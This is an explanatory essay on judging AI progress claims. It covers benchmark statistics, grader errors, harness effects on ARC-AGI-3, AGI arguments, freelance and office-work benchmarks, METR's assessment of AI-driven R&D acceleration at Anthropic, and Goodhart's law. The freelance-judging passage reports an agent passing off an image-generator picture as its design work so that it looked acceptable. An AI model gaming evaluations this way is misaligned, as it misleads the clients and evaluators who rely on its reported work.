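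### Related questions and repeated runs

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how strongly results within each group are correlated. On results from Anthropic's models, clustering raised DROP's standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34, making the test about as precise as one with 1,030 independent questions. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and clustering raised its standard error from 0.86 points to 1.62.

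Miller illustrates the consequences with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought wins two of three benchmarks by about 3 points and Galleon wins the third by 2.5, but only Galleon's win is statistically significant. That win is on MATH, which has 5,000 questions, and its standard error is only 0.7 points. Dreadnought's wins are on MGSM, whose questions are clustered, and HumanEval, which has 164 questions.

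Running each question several times reduces the noise from a model's random choices, but not the noise from the choice of questions, so ten runs of 300 questions don't count as 3,000 questions. If the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, two runs per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds. Repeated runs help even less when a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails a given task, as agents mostly did in METR's data.

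Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, because this can change the score itself. For example, if a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one-third and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, it averages 67% at the normal temperature. At temperature zero, it always gives its more probable answer, and its score rises to 75%. Two testers using these different temperatures could report scores eight points apart for the same model.

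### Comparing many models

Miller's methods compare two models at a time, but a leaderboard may list dozens. If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good models, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. In the example with paired results, this raises the number of questions needed from about 2,800 to 5,300.

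Choosing the best of many versions creates a similar problem. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a model on the same 300 questions, and their results correlate at 0.7, the top version will beat the average by about 2.9 points through luck alone. That is more than the gain in the original example. The developer can fix this by retesting that version on fresh questions.

Headline scores are often the best of several runs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists scores for six levels of reasoning effort. In the test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, the scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9%, which came from the third-highest level. The highest level scored 98.6%. ARC Prize's table has no error bars, so readers can't tell whether the extra reasoning slightly hurt the model or the 1.3-point difference was noise.

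### How often researchers report uncertainty

Bean and colleagues found that 16% of the benchmark articles they reviewed, about 71 of 445, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The articles date from 2018 to 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2026. They are all conference papers, so the figure doesn't show how often companies include error bars when they launch a model. The review also depended on judgment. When two reviewers independently read 46 of the articles, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

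Even a published error bar may be too narrow. The standard error formula assumes that the questions were sampled at random, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks sampled any of their questions that way, and many took at least some from whatever datasets were easy to obtain. If the questions leave out the hard part of a subject, the error bar doesn't account for the resulting bias.

### Wrong answers in the key and faulty graders

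Errors in a benchmark can also make its scores wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's exam questions contain errors, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked. A model that gave every correct answer could therefore lose several points, and a rise from 92% to 94% might mean only that a model's answers match more of the benchmark's mistakes.

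Faulty graders can distort scores even more. SWE-bench asks models to fix real bugs and then runs automatic tests on their repairs. For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 of the benchmark's problems. They flagged 61% because the tests might reject a correct repair, and 38% because the problem description was too vague. OpenAI then released a cleaned-up set of 500 problems, on which GPT-4o scored 33%, up from 16% on the original benchmark. Removing hard problems may explain some of the increase, but the score also rose among problems of similar difficulty.

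The paired table lets a tester do this kind of check quickly, starting with the 42 questions on which the models' results differ. Perhaps the old model wrote "0.5" on eight of them where the key had "1/2", and the grader marked those answers wrong. Correcting those eight would put the old model two questions ahead.

### When the test setup matters more than the model

ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, is the clearest case of a setup having a larger effect than a new model. ARC Prize now runs it in two ways. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features its developer built for the purpose. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the latest results, which the table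 combines with ARC Prize's for GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

GPT-6.2 scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 in the standard setup but only 0.1 points higher in the adapted one, where GPT-6 was already close to the maximum score. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard setup, at 81.2%. Comparing that score with GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% in the adapted setup would put Astra ahead, even though Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher when both models use the standard setup.

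OpenAI had noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. The setup also deleted the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra later showed the same pattern. That model scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard setup at maximum effort.

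Outside researchers got even more from existing models. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, without changing either model's weights. Part of that score came from selection, since they used the second model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

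Comparing scores from different setups can make a large gain look even larger. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in the standard setup, so GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different setup, looks like a gain of 92 points. When both models used the same setup, the gain was 55 points, which is still remarkable. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era on the strength of the 99.9%.

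ARC Prize treats both setups as legitimate because they measure different things. The adapted score is closer to how the product works, while the standard score is better for comparing developers. A shared interface still isn't perfectly neutral, because it can handicap a model whose training relied on retaining its earlier reasoning. With either setup, a fair comparison between a new model and an old one requires running both the same way.

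The old model also needs a reasonable setup. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The gain is about 16 standard errors, so chance can't explain it. But before the edit, the model repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93% of the problems. With its long-form thinking switched off, as it is by default, the unedited model scored between 44% and 52%. The edit fixed the looping, but there is little sign that it improved the model's mathematics. When Astra edited a Google model that rarely loops, that model's score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

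### Goertzel's argument about partial progress

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence: Concept, State of the Art, and Future Prospects* (2014) that partial progress toward human-level AI is much harder to test than human-level AI itself. Tests for human-level AI are fairly easy to propose, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or earning a university degree, but it is much less clear what a system halfway there should be able to do.

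Goertzel attributes this to what he calls cognitive synergy, the idea that general intelligence comes from memory, perception, reasoning and learning helping each other with problems that none of them can solve alone. For example, reasoning has too many possibilities to search unless memory suggests which ones worked before. If one part is missing, the others may lose most of their value, so a system with nearly all the right parts could still score poorly. A narrow program built for an intermediate test could score well without containing anything useful for AGI.

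Tasks that need two abilities at once offer a way to look for this. Here are results for two versions of an imaginary system:

| Tasks | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 80% | 81% |
| Planning only | 80% | 81% |
| Memory and planning together | 40% | 60% |

If success at memory and success at planning were independent, the old version should have completed about 64% of the combined tasks. It completed 40%, so it was combining the two abilities badly. The new version combines them much better, but a tester who measured each ability separately would find a gain of only one point.

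In the ARC-AGI-3 results, GPT-6 Astra could already reason well enough to complete nearly all the games, but it lost more than a third of the available score when it couldn't access its earlier reasoning. This fits Goertzel's argument well, because most of the improvement came from connecting two parts of the system.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable on Epoch's index and sets records on several other tests, but that it struggles to work out what the user wants and most of the feedback has been negative. These reactions are another reason to doubt that gains on separate tests add up to an equally large overall gain, although online reactions are not a representative sample.

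The history of language models is harder to reconcile with the strongest version of Goertzel's argument, that general intelligence needs nearly all its parts before any of them are much use. If that were true, incomplete systems should have shown little broad ability, but models improved year after year in mathematics, programming, law and languages. GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the Hendrycks scale, despite getting zero for long-term memory storage.

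The value of a gain can depend on the system's other abilities. For example, a two-point gain in planning could be almost worthless on its own but valuable once the system can remember its plans.

### Dreyfus's objection

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticized AI research from the 1960s onward, objected to calling its early successes progress. By that standard, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward reaching the moon. Each branch brings the climber measurably closer to the moon, but no amount of climbing will get him there. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with identifying the mistake of assuming that a successful first step makes the last one achievable.

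On Goertzel's argument, a system with poor scores may be close to AGI, while on Dreyfus's, a system with excellent and rising scores may be using a method that can never reach it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raises a related objection in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*. He calls the model amazing but accuses some of its admirers of the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts is true of the whole.

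Breadth is a better answer to Dreyfus than steady improvement. Chess programs improved for decades, beat the world champion in 1997 and kept improving, but they still could only play chess. OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra include 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, as well as its ARC-AGI-3 score. It is hard to describe gains across such different fields as progress on one narrow task.

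Failed predictions about where progress would stop are also evidence against Dreyfus. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI to need many more actions than people, even on games it could finish. Within six months, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort in the adapted setup used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

None of this refutes the logical point, since a method can take a system very far and still fall short. ARC Prize regards the result as meaningful progress toward generalization but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. Anyone who predicts that current methods will reach AGI still needs a reason to think that the remaining abilities resemble the ones already gained. But after so many broad gains, critics should go beyond the tree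 analogy and name an ability that these methods can't produce, along with a test that could prove the critics wrong.

How much the objection matters depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI means doing most economically valuable work, an AI that takes over one more kind of job is progress, whatever happens next. If it means having every cognitive ability people have, the last few abilities might require a completely different method, so present gains would be weak evidence of when AGI will arrive.

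### Looking for the same gain elsewhere

Testing on several benchmarks can help show both that a small gain is real and that it matters. A paired gain of 2 points on one 300-question benchmark is less than one standard error. If a model gains an average of 2 points across ten such benchmarks with independent errors, the standard error of the average is about 0.7 points, so the gain is nearly three standard errors. This works only if the tester chose the ten benchmarks before seeing the results.

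Comparing gains across benchmarks also helps identify their cause. Kearns explains that tests of the same ability should agree with each other and be distinguishable from tests of other abilities, which psychologists call convergent and discriminant validity. A model that has become better at mathematical reasoning should improve on several mathematics benchmarks written by different people. If it improves on only one, it may have learned that benchmark's style. If it improves equally on mathematics, translation and history, the cause is probably something more general, which could be better reasoning or just following the answer format more reliably.

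### A checklist for a claimed gain

1. Identify the ability that is supposed to have improved and the definition of AGI behind the claim.
2. Count the questions, and count related ones as groups. With 300 separate questions, a gap of less than about 8 points between two totals could easily be chance. With paired results and a correlation of 0.7, the threshold is about 4 points.
3. Ask for results on each question, and read the ones on which the two models' results differ. Look for wrong answer keys and correct answers that the grader rejected.
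4. Find out how many versions, settings and benchmarks the developer tried, and whether the winner did equally well on fresh questions that weren't in its training data.
5. Compare the prompts, tools, memory, number of attempts and computing budget. If any of them changed, look for the old model's score in the new setup.
6. Check that the tester ran the old model with the settings its makers recommend.
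7. Look for a similar gain on other tests of the same ability, and on tasks that combine it with other abilities.
8. If the claim is that AGI is now closer, ask which abilities are still missing and why the same method should supply them.

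## Checking a metric against paid work and research output

Even a statistically solid benchmark gain matters to most people only if the model also gets better at work somebody needs done. Psychologists call this kind of link predictive validity. An entrance exam has it if students with higher marks later do better in the course. To check an AI metric the same way, researchers can give real work to models with different scores and see how well the scores predict the results.

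A metric can predict which model does better without predicting how much useful work it does. SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark, counts a repair as correct if it passes automatic tests, but METR's *Notes* reports that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing repairs. If one agent passes the tests on 60% of the problems and another on 80%, and maintainers accept half of each agent's passing repairs, the agents produce usable repairs for 30% and 40% of the problems. The scores are then too high but rank the agents correctly. If maintainers instead accept only a third of the second agent's passing repairs, its usable share falls to about 27%, and the scores rank the agents in the wrong order. A correction based on the acceptance rate for one generation of models therefore needs to be checked on the next.

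### Blind comparison with professionals

OpenAI built its benchmark GDPval to cover a wide range of office work. It started with the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of the work on a computer. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a price quote from a spreadsheet and looks up the standards it must meet. Expert judges compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie.

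GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score in February 2026, at 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). All of today's leading models are newer.

A model's score should be compared with what a second, equally good professional would get, rather than with 100%. That professional would win as often as they lost, so if 14% of comparisons were ties, they would win 43% and score 57% for wins and ties combined. GPT-5.2 Pro had already scored well above that, yet hardly anyone would say that it could have done the 44 jobs.

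Brand and Burnham point out that each GDPval task comes as a single prompt with all the necessary files, and the AI completes it without asking the client anything. The tasks took professionals about seven hours on average, but someone else had already decided what needed doing and collected the material. A high score therefore supports the claim that people can delegate such tasks, though they would still have to do the planning and checking. The judges' preferences also don't show how bad the losing work was, because a quote with clumsy formatting and a quote with the wrong price each count as one loss.

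Scores from different years are also less comparable because about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has now passed, such as one that asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A newer model can look up what happened, so it may score higher than an older one without being better at analysis.

### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) relies mostly on jobs that clients had already paid for. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers from the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. The final set has 240 projects, including 3D models, floor plans and animated advertisements. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

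An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Human judges then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate:

| Date | Best result | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
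| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the standard error at 41.3% is about 3 points, so sampling noise can't explain a rise of this size.

Better test setups account for some of the increase. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. But more time and software alone had not been enough. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 had a much longer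 time limit and more programs than the first agents, and still scored only 4%.

The July results show how little a test-like benchmark can reveal about this kind of work. Fable 5 solved 95.0% of SWE-bench Verified, according to Digital Applied (2026), but failed 84% of the freelance projects. Its successor then raised the RLI score by 25 points, while SWE-bench Verified had room for a gain of only five. Broader measures did better at ranking the models. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by five points on the ECI and by 18.5 in ARC-AGI-3's standard setup. It also completed about twice as many freelance projects, though nobody could have predicted a lead of that size from the other two.

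Time horizons have a different weakness, because the length of a freelance project doesn't help a client predict whether a model will complete it. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took the freelancers and found that models succeeded about as often on the long ones as on the short ones. The models failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but finished in minutes some digital art that would have taken a person hours. A longer horizon may still mean that a model will do more freelance work.

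For now, the judges have to be people. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until its overall acceptance rate matched the human one on older models. On newer models its acceptance rates were far too high, at 17.9% instead of 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% instead of 8.3% for Opus 4.8, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. One reason is that finding a flaw may require the same skill as avoiding it. GPT-5.5 made a bathroom design look good by submitting a picture from an image generator, and a judge could tell only by opening the 3D file that the design itself was crude.

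Agreement between human judges also needs careful interpretation. Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed more than 94% of the time, but at launch the AI nearly always failed, and two judges who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also have agreed 94% of the time. At an automation rate of 41%, random judges would agree only about half the time, so the same level of agreement would now be evidence that the judgments are reliable.

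An automation rate of 41% also doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of remote work. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require talking to the client, which probably raises AI's scores, and back-end programming, which probably lowers them. The remaining projects are weighted heavily toward visual work. This is how GPT-5.2 could score 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the RLI, although both benchmarks are meant to measure economically valuable work.

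### Trials of people working with and without AI

Most paid work with AI still involves a person, and neither benchmark measures whether AI helps that person get more done. Researchers can measure this with a randomised trial, in which they choose at random who may use AI, or for which tasks, so that any difference in results is probably due to AI.

METR ran such a trial from February to June 2025 with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The tools in the trial are now more than a year and a half old, but people still quote the result as though it described AI in general. The trial is now mainly historical evidence that rising benchmark scores don't guarantee faster work.

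In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. For those ten, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the results unreliable for a different reason.

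The developers chose which tasks to submit before learning whether they could use AI on them. Between 30% and 50% said that they held some back because they didn't want to risk doing them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each by hand and four and a half with AI, plus two like that one:

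| Tasks submitted | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| all ten | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| only the eight ordinary ones | 40 | 36 | 10% |

The trial would show a saving of 10% for someone who works twice as fast with AI. Other developers refused to take part, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Working time became hard to record because developers worked on something else while their agents ran.

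These problems probably made AI look less useful than it was, and the bias grows as AI improves, because the developers who benefit most are the least willing to work without it. METR is considering several other designs. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but they would no longer be doing their own work. Assigning AI use by developer rather than by task would help in a similar way, but more developers would refuse, and their speeds differ so much that the trial would need many more participants.

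### Records of AI use inside Anthropic

A company can examine its own records without asking anyone to stop using AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

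This measure covers work the company wanted done, so it addresses the question more directly than a benchmark does. But the share can rise without AI taking over anything people used to do. If staff lead 100 projects and Claude then leads 35 small extra ones that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude leads 26% of the projects and the staff are as busy as before. A share weighted by importance could be much lower. Anthropic's own models also supplied the ratings behind the estimate. After what happened with the AI judge of freelance work, I'd want to compare a sample of those ratings with ratings by staff.

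Code is easier to count. The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* in mid-2026, and Anthropic's October securities filing put the share above 90% for September. According to the filing, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Nobody thinks the amount of code is a good measure of research output. If it were, Anthropic would be doing in about eight days what took a year in 2024.

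Much of the extra code that AI produces has little value. For this reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that AI writing 90% of code would make engineers less than twice as productive. When code takes almost no effort to produce, people create throwaway scripts and charts that they would once have done without.

The work that AI doesn't speed up also limits the overall gain, an effect known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law. If an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI cuts that time to zero, the other 60% remains, so the engineer can do at most 1.67 times as much work. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran into this limit when human review became the slowest step.

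A large increase in code implies a much smaller increase in output, though the size of the difference depends on the assumptions. If output grew with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would double output and 45 times as much would multiply it by 3.6. If it grew with the square root, output would multiply by 2.8 and 6.7. Thomas Kwa at METR used standard economic assumptions to argue that an earlier eightfold increase in code at Anthropic implied that researchers had become more than twice as productive. The argument is reasonable, but its result depends much more on those assumptions than on the amount of code.

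### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview about 15 staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, assesses whether the company's models are improving faster and how much of the change is due to AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

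The main public evidence is the slope of the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The data included models that Anthropic never released, which METR could date by the day most employees got access to them. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

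| Analysis | Current pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI with other modelling choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 |

METR suggests that the 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which would also make the later rise look steeper.

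METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher described how AI could contribute. Coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so people left some experiments undone, but with AI's help they now test many more ideas.

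Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions but not what had been redacted. It conceded that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR took no payment and kept control of its conclusions, so the twofold figure deserves more weight than a company's own claim. But readers who want to test it have little more than the AECI, which gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9.

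### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

METR's figure measures how fast models improve, and researchers must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She treats capability as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast.

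Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much, or roughly ten times after allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate.

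I don't think the match adds much. Staff answered the polls with emoji reactions, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. In a review of one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports, METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey for its sample size and framing. The calculation is also so flexible that almost any answer from the staff would have matched some version of it. Tripling progress would take about five times the labour if labour mattered twice as much as computing power, and 27 times if it mattered half as much.

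The twofold estimate is more useful for testing claims about bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that some economists expected extra research labour to achieve little without a matching increase in computing power. A doubling driven mostly by labour is strong evidence against that view. Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow research later.

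### Twice as fast in what units?

A claim that progress has doubled in speed holds only if every point on the scale represents the same amount of progress. If a company's best score rose from 120 to 140 over two years and from 140 to 160 in the third, its pace would appear to have doubled from 10 points a year to 20.

But if a point above 140 represents only 60% as much ability as a point below it, the last year's gain is worth 12 of the old points, and the pace rose by just 20%. This is a practical worry for the AECI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from this assumption.

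One way to get firmer units is to fix the result and measure the resources, such as time, needed to reach it. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that METR has studied, people and AI agents try to train a small language model to a set prediction loss in the shortest time. Minutes are equal units, but someone still has to decide whether to measure progress by minutes saved or by the number of times the record has halved. If the record falls from 40 minutes to 20 and then to 10, the second improvement is half as large as the first in minutes saved, but the same size in halvings. The contest also covers only a small part of AI research.

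### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

The units matter because Anthropic has tied a safety rule to them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's policy for managing risks from its models, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarizes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

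In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, which METR also read. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just under 2x, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

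By early November, Anthropic had said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who had no part in her METR colleagues' assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values below and above two, so its result doesn't settle the matter. METR also compared the current pace with the pace over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If a company averaged 10 points a year but managed 12 in its best sustained stretch, a current pace of 20 would be twice the average but only about 1.7 times the best.

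Still, a warning should come early, and if Anthropic waited until every reasonable analysis gave a figure above two, it would probably act long after the real speed-up had passed that level. It would make more sense to treat the threshold as met once there is a substantial chance that it has been, and METR's evidence is enough to show such a chance. The rule should also specify the version of the index and the baseline in advance. Otherwise the company could change the figure from 1.9 to 2.1, or back, by refitting a curve.

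### Money as a yardstick

Revenue avoids the problem of units, because twice as many dollars is always twice as much money. It also shows that customers find the product worth paying for, which no benchmark can show. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. It was growing at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 he covered.

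That looks like an acceleration, but it can happen without any company speeding up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Take one company with revenue of $10 billion that grows 3.5-fold every year, and another with $1 billion that grows tenfold:

| Year | First company | Second company | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $1 billion | $11 billion | |
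| 1 | $35 billion | $10 billion | $45 billion | 4.1-fold |
| 2 | $123 billion | $100 billion | $223 billion | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | $429 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,429 billion | 6.4-fold |

The total grows faster each year only because the second company makes up more of it.

Revenue also depends on how many people use a model and what they pay, as well as on what the model can do. Claude Fable 5.2 is more capable than Fable 5.1 and costs less per token, so customers who bought the same number of tokens would spend less on the better model. Competition from free models can push prices far below what the work is worth to the buyer. Adoption takes time because a company has to test a model, rewrite its procedures and train its staff. Revenue this quarter may therefore reflect abilities that models have had for a year, and it could keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving.

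A fixed set of jobs removes adoption from the calculation. Mazeika and colleagues propose two money measures for the RLI. One is dollars earned, the total price of the projects that an AI completes. The other is autoflation, the percentage by which the cost of the whole set falls when the client uses the cheapest acceptable worker for each project, human or AI. Suppose four projects cost $100, $200, $200 and $2,000 when freelancers do them, and an AI can complete the first three:

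| Measure | AI costs $50 per project | AI costs $150 per project |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 75% | 75% |
| Dollars earned | $500 of $2,500 (20%) | $500 of $2,500 (20%) |
| Autoflation | 14% | 4% |

The AI does three-quarters of the projects, but they are the small ones, so the client saves little on them if the AI is expensive. The higher price is plausible. In the July tests, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, while half of all the projects had originally cost $200 or less.

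Of the money measures, I would choose autoflation for tracking what AI can do, because it has a real unit and doesn't depend on how many customers have signed up. But it combines ability with price, so I would report it with the automation rate. If the AI in the example became cheaper without getting better, autoflation would rise from 4% to 14% while the automation rate stayed at 75%.

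## Keeping a metric informative once developers aim at it

A developer can raise its agents' automation rate on the Remote Labor Index by making them better at freelance work in general, or by training them on jobs that closely resemble the 240 in the test. The second approach may be quicker, but it may do little to improve the agents' performance on other freelance jobs.

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its usual wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

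In practice, a metric usually becomes less informative gradually. Suppose a benchmark score is the sum of general ability and skill specific to that test, and the two are independent and normally distributed. If ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across models and test-specific skill has one of 3, the higher scorer of two random models is also the abler one about 91% of the time. If some developers then train hard for the test and others don't, the standard deviation of test-specific skill might grow to 10, and the higher scorer would be the abler one only 75% of the time. If they all train equally hard, the ranking stays the same, but every score rises without any gain in ability.

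### Contamination

When a benchmark is built from public material, its questions often end up in models' training data. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from open-source projects, and the human repairs are online too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each problem for 15 turns, trying to draw out details it had not supplied. All three could recite parts of some problems or repairs. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the repair, including the line numbers.

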